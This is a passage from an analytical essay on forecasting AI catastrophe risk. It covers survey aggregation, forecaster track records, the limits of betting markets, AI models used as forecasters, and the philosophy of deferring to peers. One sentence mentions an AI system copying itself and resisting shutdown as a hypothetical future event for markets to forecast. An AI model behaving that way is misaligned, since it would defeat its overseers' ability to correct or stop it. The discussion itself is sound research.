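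Independent draws also make the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. If the first step happens, that is strong evidence for the forecaster who gave it 99%, so the probability of the second step should rise from 54.5% to about 91%, but the simulation leaves it at 54.5%.

In the two-step example with answers of 5%, 50% and 95%, suppose each expert gives the same answer to both steps. The possible products are then 0.25%, 25% and 90.25%. Their mean is 38.5%, compared with 25% for independent draws, and the extra 13.5 percentage points are the covariance between the two answers.

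Real respondents are less consistent than this, but keeping each person's six answers together still changes the survey results a good deal:

| How Bates combined the answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing each step independently | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiplying each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The arithmetic mean nearly doubles, to more than the 15% that the essay was meant to lower. Missing answers may explain a little of the difference.

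Bates replied that the correlations between steps were larger than chance would produce but mostly involved the difficulty of alignment. Merging the most closely linked steps to leave four also made little difference to the headline estimate. Bates thought an error of about half was tolerable when people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more. That is a fair defence of the 1.6%, which rises only to 2.3% when corrected, but not of the arithmetic mean, which the correction changes by almost eight percentage points.

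It's unclear whether we should keep all of the correlation. Some people may be pessimistic about every step because they have a consistent picture of how AI will develop, and others because they are gloomy. Mixing different people's answers discards the consistent picture, but it also stops a gloomy person's errors from compounding. If both kinds of pessimism are present, the best mean for this group is probably between 10% and 17%. This isn't a neutral estimate of the risk, because the group volunteered from forums where worry about AI is common.

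Jaime Sevilla, who generally favours the geometric mean of odds, thought the essay's main fault was assuming independence. Commenting under Schukraft's announcement, he said Bates should have pooled each person's total risk instead. For this survey, his method gives 2.3% using totals calculated from people's answers to the six steps, but 23.2% using the totals they gave when asked directly. Bates thought the respondents were fairly consistent, because 23.2% is close to the 18.7% product of the averages. But individual respondents' totals match their own steps much less closely. Either the steps leave out routes to catastrophe that people had in mind, or many people's estimates were too low for the steps or too high for the total.

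### Finding out which world we are in

Bates's strongest point is that an average can hide something worth learning. In one of the essay's discussions, Bates compares AI risk to buying a house in a neighbourhood where an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses. Each of those houses has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and each of the others has a 1% chance.

Suppose Smith wired one house in five, a fire costs $200,000, and $15,000 of rewiring would prevent any fire this year. The average risk is 10.8%, so the expected loss is $21,600 and an owner who knows nothing more should rewire. An owner who went by the median risk of 1% would expect to lose only $2,000 and would wrongly leave the wiring alone. If the owner can find out who did the work, they need to rewire only if it was Smith. Their expected cost then falls from $15,000 to $4,600, so the information is worth up to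 $10,400.

Bates thinks AI policy is in a similar position. If the risk is high, it may be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to reduce it. If the risk is low, governments could treat it more like natural pandemics, mostly responding when one breaks out. Research that distinguished the two cases could therefore be very valuable, even if it left today's average estimate unchanged.

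We can't use the simulation to estimate how valuable this research would be, though, because it measures disagreement between people. One person may answer 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or very hard and that research could soon show which, while another may give the same answer because they think survival depends on luck that no research could predict. The survey records the same number for both. Half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, but this doesn't mean research has an even chance of showing that our own risk is that low.

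Bates also found that two steps best separated simulated worlds with a risk below 3% from those above 35%. The first was whether people would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. A world can count as low-risk on that step merely because people are likely to use AI to cause the disaster themselves, so its low risk figure is not reassuring. The second was whether a misaligned AGI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. This step also explains most of the gap between the self-described experts and the whole sample, and it is one of the premises on which superforecasters were far more optimistic than Carlsmith. Bates therefore recommends more research on whether people could contain such a system.

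## Which forecasters have earned more weight

When AI risk forecasts are combined in a weighted average, the weights can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Combining the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration gives an estimate of 2.1% if the concerned group gets a tenth of the weight, and 18% if it gets nine-tenths.

The usual way to weight forecasters is by their past accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, cites a growing body of research showing that forecasting skill is a stable trait. The paper's own data come from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Nobody has a record of forecasting what superintelligence does, so we have to judge people by their accuracy on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

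### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. They covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of tournament participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, with an average score at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

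The groups were not equally good at forecasting AI, though. The table shows the probability each gave to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
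| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

To turn these figures into weights, someone with no prior view about which group forecasts AI better can start at even odds and, for each outcome, multiply by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities. Together, the four ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are not four separate tests. Counted as one test of average strength, they favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1.

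Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The climate forecasts presumably came from different experts, so their errors are a poor reason to give less weight to AI experts' views on AI.

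Neither group beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extends the trend. When predicting "no change" works this well, people score well mostly by expecting things to carry on as before. That habit is useful, but whether it holds for superintelligence is what people disagree about.

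The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a strong link, but it could have missed a weak one because 38 questions give a very noisy measure of a person's skill.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by only about 9%, because both groups thought this was likely.

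### What underestimating AI progress implies

Someone who underestimated AI progress probably expects superintelligence too late, and so underestimates the unconditional probability of catastrophe. Their conditional estimate, the risk if superintelligence is built, may not be too low. If news about AI raises someone's probability of superintelligence by 2050 from 10% to 40%, their probability that it arrives by then and causes a catastrophe can quadruple without any change in their conditional estimate.

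This correction can also be very small. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were already 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely raise their estimate of catastrophe, unless they also changed their view of how soon superintelligence would follow.

Faster progress should still raise the conditional estimate of anyone who thinks time to prepare matters. But people who expected AI with today's abilities to be catastrophic have some evidence that they were too worried, because those abilities arrived early and civilisation has survived. That survival should barely change the estimates of people who expect the danger to begin only with superintelligence.

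A forecaster who misjudged how quickly language models would learn mathematics may not understand these systems well enough to judge how easily people could control them. That is a reason to give their conditional estimate less weight, but we can't infer from it whether the estimate is too high or too low. The risk also depends on how governments and companies respond to danger, and superforecasters may be better at predicting that than AI experts are.

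On this record, AI experts have earned somewhat more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but neither group has earned more on what happens afterwards.

### A forecast for 2040 that came true in 2026

Experts showed the same underestimation in a later forecast. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked their panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. The median expert gave 60%, while a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

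About a year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of a second problem on the list, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several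 independent programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein ran a separate check and found no errors.

A 60% forecast is consistent with the event happening, but the event happened surprisingly early. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would mean about 6% in the first year. A forecast of 81% would mean about 10.5% in the first year, and 30% only about 2.4%. Most experts presumably expected the yearly chance to grow as AI improved, so their first-year figures would be even lower.

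By this reckoning, the early solution favours an expert who gave 81% over one who gave 30% by about 4.5 to 1. But it is another case of AI learning mathematics faster than people expected, so it adds little to what the benchmarks and the olympiad already showed. It also does little to help decide whose view of the risk to trust.

### Why betting markets can't price extinction

Prediction markets can't weight forecasts of human extinction the way they weight other forecasts. Normally, confident traders bet more and traders who are often wrong lose money, so the price of a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens is a rough estimate of the event's probability. But nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if humans go extinct, so it is worth nothing to a buyer whether the risk is 1% or 90%.

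Betting on survival doesn't solve the problem. A ticket that pays $100 in 2050 if humanity still exists should cost the same as a safe bond that pays $100 in 2050, because the bond is also worthless if everyone is dead. We therefore can't infer the risk by comparing their prices.

People sometimes avoid this problem by paying the pessimist in advance. A sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. With an ordinary loan at 5% interest, the pessimist would repay $162.89. The table shows the repayment at which a pessimist who cares only about the expected sum would break even.

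| Pessimist's probability of extinction within ten years | Repayment |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $163.05 |
| 1% | $164.53 |
| 10% | $180.99 |
| 50% | $325.78 |

Such a bet can distinguish someone at 50% from someone at 1%, but not someone at 1% from someone at 0.1%, because that changes the repayment by only $1.48, about as much as raising the interest rate from 5% to 5.1%. The sceptic also has to allow for the chance that the pessimist spends the money and can't repay it.

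Forecasting websites that award points instead of money have a similar problem. If a question about extinction resolves, it resolves "no", so answering 0% scores best. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave people to settle the bets, but betting on it would make sense only if the exchange and the money were likely to survive. Markets are much more useful for earlier events, such as whether an AI system copies itself and resists being shut down by 2030. Someone still has to judge what each event would imply about the risk of existential catastrophe.

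### Scoring people on each other's answers

The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which the organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams get their scores within days, even on questions about the next century.

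Reciprocal scoring rewards a team for predicting another team's forecast. It resembles a contest imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which people win by choosing the faces that other contestants will choose, whatever they think of the faces themselves. Reciprocal scoring is meant to make honesty the winning strategy. If the other team is working hard to find the true probability, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. This holds only if everyone expects everyone else to look for the true probability. Two teams could also score perfectly by agreeing in advance to say 1%, or by both guessing a number that the other is likely to have heard. Karger and colleagues want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, but this is harder to achieve for AI risk because so many well-known estimates already exist.

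They call this a silver standard, while the gold standard is checking forecasts against events. They think the silver standard is credible only if it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict things that people can check. They report that the two kinds of score correlate highly, at least in the short run, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts about 2100.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This would be a reason to give low estimates more weight if skill at predicting others' views indicated good judgment about the risk.

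Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose the median answer is 1%. Someone who believes 1% and expects others to agree will predict the median perfectly without any special skill. Someone who believes 20% and partly allows for disagreement might predict 6%, and get a worse score even if the true risk is 20%. When most participants give low estimates, this habit alone would produce the pattern the tournament found. The people most worried about AI did overestimate others' long-range forecasts.

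The later accuracy results also weaken the argument for low estimates. If the low estimates came from generally better judgment, the people who gave them should have done better on the 38 resolved questions, but they did no better than anyone else. A commenter on the tournament's announcement says that several forecasters who did especially well in Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, including Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that these are only a few cases, that many of the forecasters know one another, and that someone already worried about AI would be more likely to notice such cases.

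### How a predicted vote became a probability

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. Broad scenarios are hard to judge true or false, so the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the closest to reality. The expert panel's answer for rapid progress by 2030 was 23%, which the institute first presented as a probability.

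*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30%, and so does one who is 99% sure of it. Three experts with very different views could all have answered 23%:

| What the expert believes | Probability of rapid progress |
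|---|---|
| Progress will certainly be moderate, but 23% of the panel will call it rapid | 0% |
| If progress is rapid, 95% of the panel will say so; if not, 5% will still call it rapid | 20% |
| If progress is rapid, only half the panel will say so; if not, almost nobody will call it rapid | About 45% |

The same critic, commenting under titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, recalls a separate mistake. Some summaries gave the 23% as the chance that the rapid scenario would happen, although the question was only about which of the three scenarios would best match reality. A scenario can be the best match and still be wrong in many details. The institute quickly accepted this point.

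Anyone who used the 23% to weight the panel's later estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress would have carried the mistake into the overall estimate.

### Asking AI models instead

Language models are now another source of forecasts. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard, described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard takes the median answer of four leading models, at launch two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

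The first published results, from 10 September, resemble some older human forecasts. All the figures below are probabilities of an AI-caused global catastrophe, though the definitions differ slightly.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
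| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI capabilities. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The median forecast for March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumes a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which means faster progress than its median forecast. Under that assumption, the models' estimates of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Because the condition is only six months of moderately fast progress, this result can't be used to estimate the risk given superintelligence.

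The institute's main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But a benchmark can score only questions that have resolved, so the models' record has the same weakness as the superforecasters' own. In the 2022 tournament, skill on such questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

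In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models without web access how likely extinction or similar disempowerment was, with no end date. Their median estimate was 10%, and they gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

### Evidence or echo

Because models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, they probably make many of the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

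n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters.

| Correlation between errors | 4 models are worth | 241 models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody can measure how correlated the models' errors are on AI risk, because that would require knowing the right answer. If the correlation were 0.5, asking 241 models would be hardly better than asking four.

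Some of Kauk's results are hard to explain as simple repetition. Estimates rose with a model's price, which usually tracks capability, from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (units of text) to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's best guess but raised the top of its plausible range. Better models may assess the danger better, or they may have absorbed more of the specialist writing on AI risk, whose writers tend to give high numbers.

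The release dates are evidence against the first reading. If greater capability raised models' estimates, newer models should give higher estimates than older models at the same price, because they are generally more capable. Kauk found no clear trend with release date after controlling for price and other factors. Newer models did agree more closely with one another, but that may only be because their training data have more in common.

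AIRO's models could look up human forecasts. Their 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice those of the institute's latest panel, so they weren't just copying it. Their close match with the tournament's AI experts looks suspicious, but some of it is probably luck, since individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The models also gave a 19% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, against the panel's 10%, so their higher figure for AI may partly reflect higher estimates of catastrophic risk in general.

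Searching the web also exposes models to misreported human estimates. The post that launched AIRO describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he gave that figure for things going "really, really badly".

For now, anyone who has already counted the surveys of researchers and the forecasting tournaments should give the models very little extra weight, to avoid counting the same people twice. Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answers when developers keep published estimates out of their training data. A similar test of AIRO could block its models from reading other people's forecasts. Even then, the models would have learned from human arguments about AI, so their estimates would be like those of a newcomer who had read the arguments but not the estimates.

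## The case for and against deferring to others

Anyone who weights other forecasters by their reliability also has to decide how much weight to give themselves. Epistemic modesty means adjusting your estimate because of who believes what and how reliable they are, rather than because of the arguments themselves. Nearly everyone accepts some of it. If you think the bins go out on Thursday but all your neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday, you should doubt your memory. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) gives this example and argues for a much stronger version, in which your own conviction should, in virtually all cases, count for no more than the opinion of one equally reliable person.

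### Two people and a tree

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well informed and equally likely to be right. They tell each other all their reasons, but Adam still gives 80% and Beatrice 40%. A third person, Oliver, knows only these two figures and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they have the same information and what it supports can't depend on which of them is thinking about it.

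We can use the Brier score, where lower is better, to measure what Oliver gains by averaging the two forecasts. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while 60% scores 0.36. Either way, averaging their forecasts beats following one of them at random by 0.04 on average.

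Adam may feel that 60% ignores what he knows about the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already includes everything he knows about them. If Adam averages the compromise of 60% with his own 80%, he counts his own view twice and gets 70%, which gives his opinion three times as much weight as Beatrice's.

The benefit of averaging grows with the size of the group. If people's errors are independent and centred on zero, an average of ten estimates typically has about a third of one person's error, and an average of 100 has a tenth. Lewis accepts, though, that a simple average isn't always the right way to pool opinions.

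When other people know more than you do, you should move more than halfway toward their estimate. Lewis compares an amateur to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

### "How are you better?"

Many people accept this in general but make an exception for the question they are considering. A student on an introductory economics course may learn that a minimum wage can put people out of work, and conclude that minimum wages are a mistake. But economists know that argument and still disagree about the policy, so they probably know things that the student doesn't.

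Lewis thinks anyone who dismisses experts as biased or points to their past mistakes has to answer the question "How are you better?" Economists may forecast badly, but that doesn't help an amateur who forecasts no better and knows less economics. Political bias may distort the amateur's judgment as much as the economists'. Even if only the experts are biased, their years of study may more than make up for it. And if the experts really are hopeless, some other group, such as thoughtful people outside the profession, may still be more reliable than the amateur.

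Lewis says that someone with new evidence should estimate what the experts would think after seeing it, allowing for people's tendency to overrate their own discoveries. They can also show it to the experts and find out. He passes on a suggestion that a sceptic and the person with the new argument bet on how an expert will respond. They pay the expert to read the argument, and the sceptic covers the fee only if the expert moves substantially towards the new view.

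### Two probabilities for one person

Lewis recommends keeping track of two probabilities. One is your own estimate, which he calls "credence by my lights", and the other is your adjusted estimate, or "credence all things considered". Adam's own estimate is 80% and his adjusted estimate is 60%. Lewis thinks people should usually act on their adjusted estimates but publish their own estimates, because publishing adjusted ones leads others to count the same opinion more than once.

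Suppose Beatrice originally estimates 40%, hears Adam's estimate of 80%, and moves to 60%, but announces only the 60%. Charlie, another peer, originally estimates 40%. The average of the three original estimates is 53%, but Charlie averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. Adam's original estimate makes up half of that result and Beatrice's only a sixth.

Widespread deference can do much more damage than this. Suppose 100 people estimate a cow's weight in turn, with independent errors. If they all announce their own estimates, the typical error of the group's average is a tenth of one person's. Now suppose everyone after the first person announces a blend of 80% the average so far and 20% their own estimate. The typical error of the final average is then about 44% of one person's, which makes it only about as accurate as the average of five independent estimates. Early errors stay in the average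 because later people barely correct them.

Deference also reduces the incentive to investigate. If everyone adopted the consensus, nobody would find the evidence that shows it is wrong. Lewis answers that people can work on and argue for an unpopular theory while accepting that it is probably mistaken. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach his own conclusions about economic models but says that, if made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis admits that many people may find this hard to sustain and that some discoveries may depend on overconfidence.

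The worry about group learning is therefore a good reason not to hide your own estimate or give up independent work. It is a weak objection to deferring in private, since Adam can publish his own estimate of 80% and bet at 60%.

### The equal weight view

Many philosophers defend the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion should count as much as your own. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that our evidence is incomplete and that we don't always respond to it well. In his best-known example (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement*, 2018), friends are splitting a restaurant bill. You calculate that each person owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at mental arithmetic gets $45. You should now think the two answers about equally likely. This averages your probabilities with your friend's, rather than the dollar amounts,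 so you needn't believe that the answer is $44. Christensen concludes that disagreement among competent people should often make them much less confident.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that giving an equally good judge's opinion anything other than equal weight leads to absurdity. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider equally good judges, watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Each time you disagree about the winner, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You would then conclude that you were the better judge, without having checked a single result. To avoid this, you have to give yourself a 50% chance of being right each time.

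Absurd answers are a problem for the equal weight view. If your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you surely don't have to take that as seriously as your own answer of $43. Elga replies that your confidence should match the chance you would have given yourself, before doing the sum, of being right if this kind of disagreement arose. You would presumably have said that if your friend's answer seemed insane to you, the mistake was probably theirs. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes, the same reasoning puts your confidence back at 50%.

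The philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains such cases differently. She thinks you can dismiss a colleague's denial that 2 + 2 = 4 because your belief was so well justified before the disagreement. You also know that you are sober and sincere, and you can't be as sure that your colleague is.

Christensen's lottery example shows that being very confident beforehand isn't enough to justify staying that confident when someone disagrees. Your friend has one of a million tickets, and the ticket's number in the draw is the sum of three printed numbers. You add them and find that the ticket lost, but your friend adds them and announces a win. You were 99.9999% sure beforehand that the ticket would lose, but you should now be much less sure. Suppose each of you adds wrongly 1% of the time, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any number in the draw. Either the ticket won and you made a mistake,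 or it lost and your friend made a mistake that happened to give the winning number. The ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and a wrong total has the same chance of matching the winning number. If your friend isn't joking, the two explanations are therefore almost exactly equally likely.

### When the evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view throws away the evidence that people were arguing about. Suppose you and a peer have the same evidence, and it supports a probability of 20%. You read it correctly and say 20%, but your peer misreads it and says 80%. The main views give different advice on what to do once you learn of the disagreement:

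| View | You (first said 20%) | Your peer (first said 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% |
| Extra weight for oneself (here 70%) | 38% | 62% |
| Total evidence (Kelly) | Between 20% and 50% | Between 20% and 50% |
| Right reasons | 20% | 20% |

Kelly thinks it implausible that two people who disagree should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. He objects that the equal weight view treats people who have the original evidence as if they didn't. The same objection applies to Lewis's use of Oliver. Oliver should say 60% because the two opinions are all the evidence he has, but Adam and Beatrice have also seen the tree.

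In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports only 30%, but two peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, they should settle on 80%, and that belief is then reasonable. Kelly thinks two people can't make a bad belief reasonable just by averaging their estimates. Some defenders of the view reply that agreement between two competent people is strong evidence, even when it is misleading. Christensen's answer is more convincing. He argues that averaging can be a reasonable response to disagreement even if the final belief is unreasonable because of a mistake both people made earlier.

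Kelly's own proposal, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, without fixing how much weight each gets. One peer's opinion may matter little when the original evidence is strong. As more peers reach their conclusions independently, their combined opinions matter more, until they outweigh almost everything else.

Agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they formed their views independently. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Students who adopt a teacher's view add little to the evidence from the teacher's opinion.

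The total evidence view is hard to follow, though, because the peer who said 80% also believes they have read the evidence correctly and will try to stay close to 80%. Kelly accepts that we can't always tell whether we have reasoned well. If you can tell that you have, perhaps because a proof passes every check, you have good reason to think your opponent is less likely to be right this time, and the equal weight view lets you use that reason. Otherwise, Kelly may be right about which belief the evidence supports, but Lewis's averaging is still the better policy for someone who has to choose a number.

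### Standing firm when you are right

Under the right reasons view, which goes further, anyone who read the evidence correctly needn't change their opinion at all. Kelly defended a version of it in 2005, arguing that the two opposing opinions cancel out and leave the original evidence as it was. Michael Titelbaum has since defended the view on the grounds that a mistake about what is rational is always itself a failure of rationality, so no amount of misleading testimony can make it rational to abandon a correct response to the evidence.

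Kelly changed his mind, and one of his examples shows why. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, but one colleague after another examines it independently and says that it isn't. After the whole profession has rejected the proof, the mathematician can't reasonably remain almost certain of it. If the profession's verdict should lower the mathematician's confidence a lot, the first colleague's should lower it a little.

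Other philosophers defend giving your own view some extra weight, because everyone has to rely on their own faculties before they can trust anybody else's. Elga's horse-race example is a serious problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument from self-reliance would also seem to let a beginner discount an expert's opinion.

### Does modesty undermine itself?

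The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Brian Weatherson points out, and many able philosophers reject it. Anyone who holds it therefore seems obliged to become less confident in it. Lewis concedes that views like his are in the minority among epistemologists and among his more intelligent friends. Christensen told the philosophy site 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He also suspects that he is a bit more confident than he should be according to the view.

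One reply is that a principle can be true even if we can't reasonably believe it in some circumstances. In Christensen's example, you have thought casually about a question for ten minutes, and then learn that 1,000 people, most of them smarter and better informed than you, have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion. You should obviously change your mind. But if 1,000 such people rejected the principle behind this advice, the principle would tell you to reject it too.

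Elga later argued that a fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to make an exception for itself. Lewis likewise recommends being modest about everything except modesty. He admits this is inelegant, and critics call such exceptions arbitrary. Lewis also suspects that many of his opponents are defending a person's right to stand firm, and that they would not claim people who do so are more accurate.

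The objection applies to Lewis's strong form, to Kelly's view, and to any other view that requires people to revise their opinions when enough of their peers disagree. Anyone who holds such a view must therefore add an exception or accept some instability. But the objection gives no reason to think that people who ignore their peers make better forecasts.

*Epistemic modesty*, a 2017 blog post, raises a related problem. Suppose you are 90% sure of something, but your reasoning may be flawed, so you move a tenth of the way towards 50% and reach 86%. The reasoning behind that correction may also be flawed, so you move again, to 82.4%. After twenty rounds you are at 55%, and if you continue you will have almost no view either way.

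The post offers no easy way to end the repeated corrections, but each one needs its own justification. If people like you are right 86% of the time when they feel 90% sure, 86% already allows for your mistakes, so correcting it again without new evidence counts the same mistakes twice.

### Who counts as a peer?

If you have to give equal weight to every intelligent person who disagrees with you, you may have to suspend judgment on most of politics and philosophy. Elga thinks this rarely happens, because you have fewer peers than you might think. When you and a friend disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge the friend's reliability from past sums without assuming anything about the answer. That is harder with moral and political questions. In Elga's example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment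 from dying infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to defer.

One could object that Ann is judging Beth by opinions that Beth also disputes. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside everything they disagree about, she has too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so she can't use the equal weight view to decide how much weight to give Beth's opinion.

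This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it has serious drawbacks. Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way, and both will end up deferring mostly to people who already agree with them. It is also unclear why Ann may act as if she were the more reliable one when she has no independent opinion about which of them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to body weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell which of them is heavier, you have to plan as if they did. Similarly, you may have to treat an opponent as a peer if you can't compare their reliability with your own. Elga accepts that when a disagreement is less deep than Ann and Beth's, his view can require both people to suspend judgment. He thinks such cases are only a small share of hotly disputed matters, but says his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

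Lewis has a similar problem in choosing which experts to follow. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that nobody would soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Most people believe in God and most philosophers don't, but most philosophers of religion do, perhaps because believers are more likely to enter that field. Deciding which group to trust requires thinking about the subject itself, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary.

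Lewis admits that strong modesty does worse in such cases. He suggests that people could use their own judgment on how the parts of a question fit together and defer to the relevant experts on each part. For example, astronomers who thought space travel impossible agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it would need, but the astronomers weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce it.

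The difficulty of identifying peers is mainly a problem for the strong form of deference, which gives your own view no more weight than any one peer's and almost none compared with a body of experts. To follow it, you need to know fairly accurately who the peers and experts are. A rough idea is enough if you only move a good part of the way towards well-informed critics.

### Yudkowsky's case for beating the experts

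In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that modesty lets mistakes persist. People who never rely on their own judgment don't find out where it is good, and an institution's error can last for decades if everyone who notices it assumes that they must have misunderstood. He recommends deciding when to trust your own judgment by asking whether anyone who could correct a mistake has an incentive to do so.

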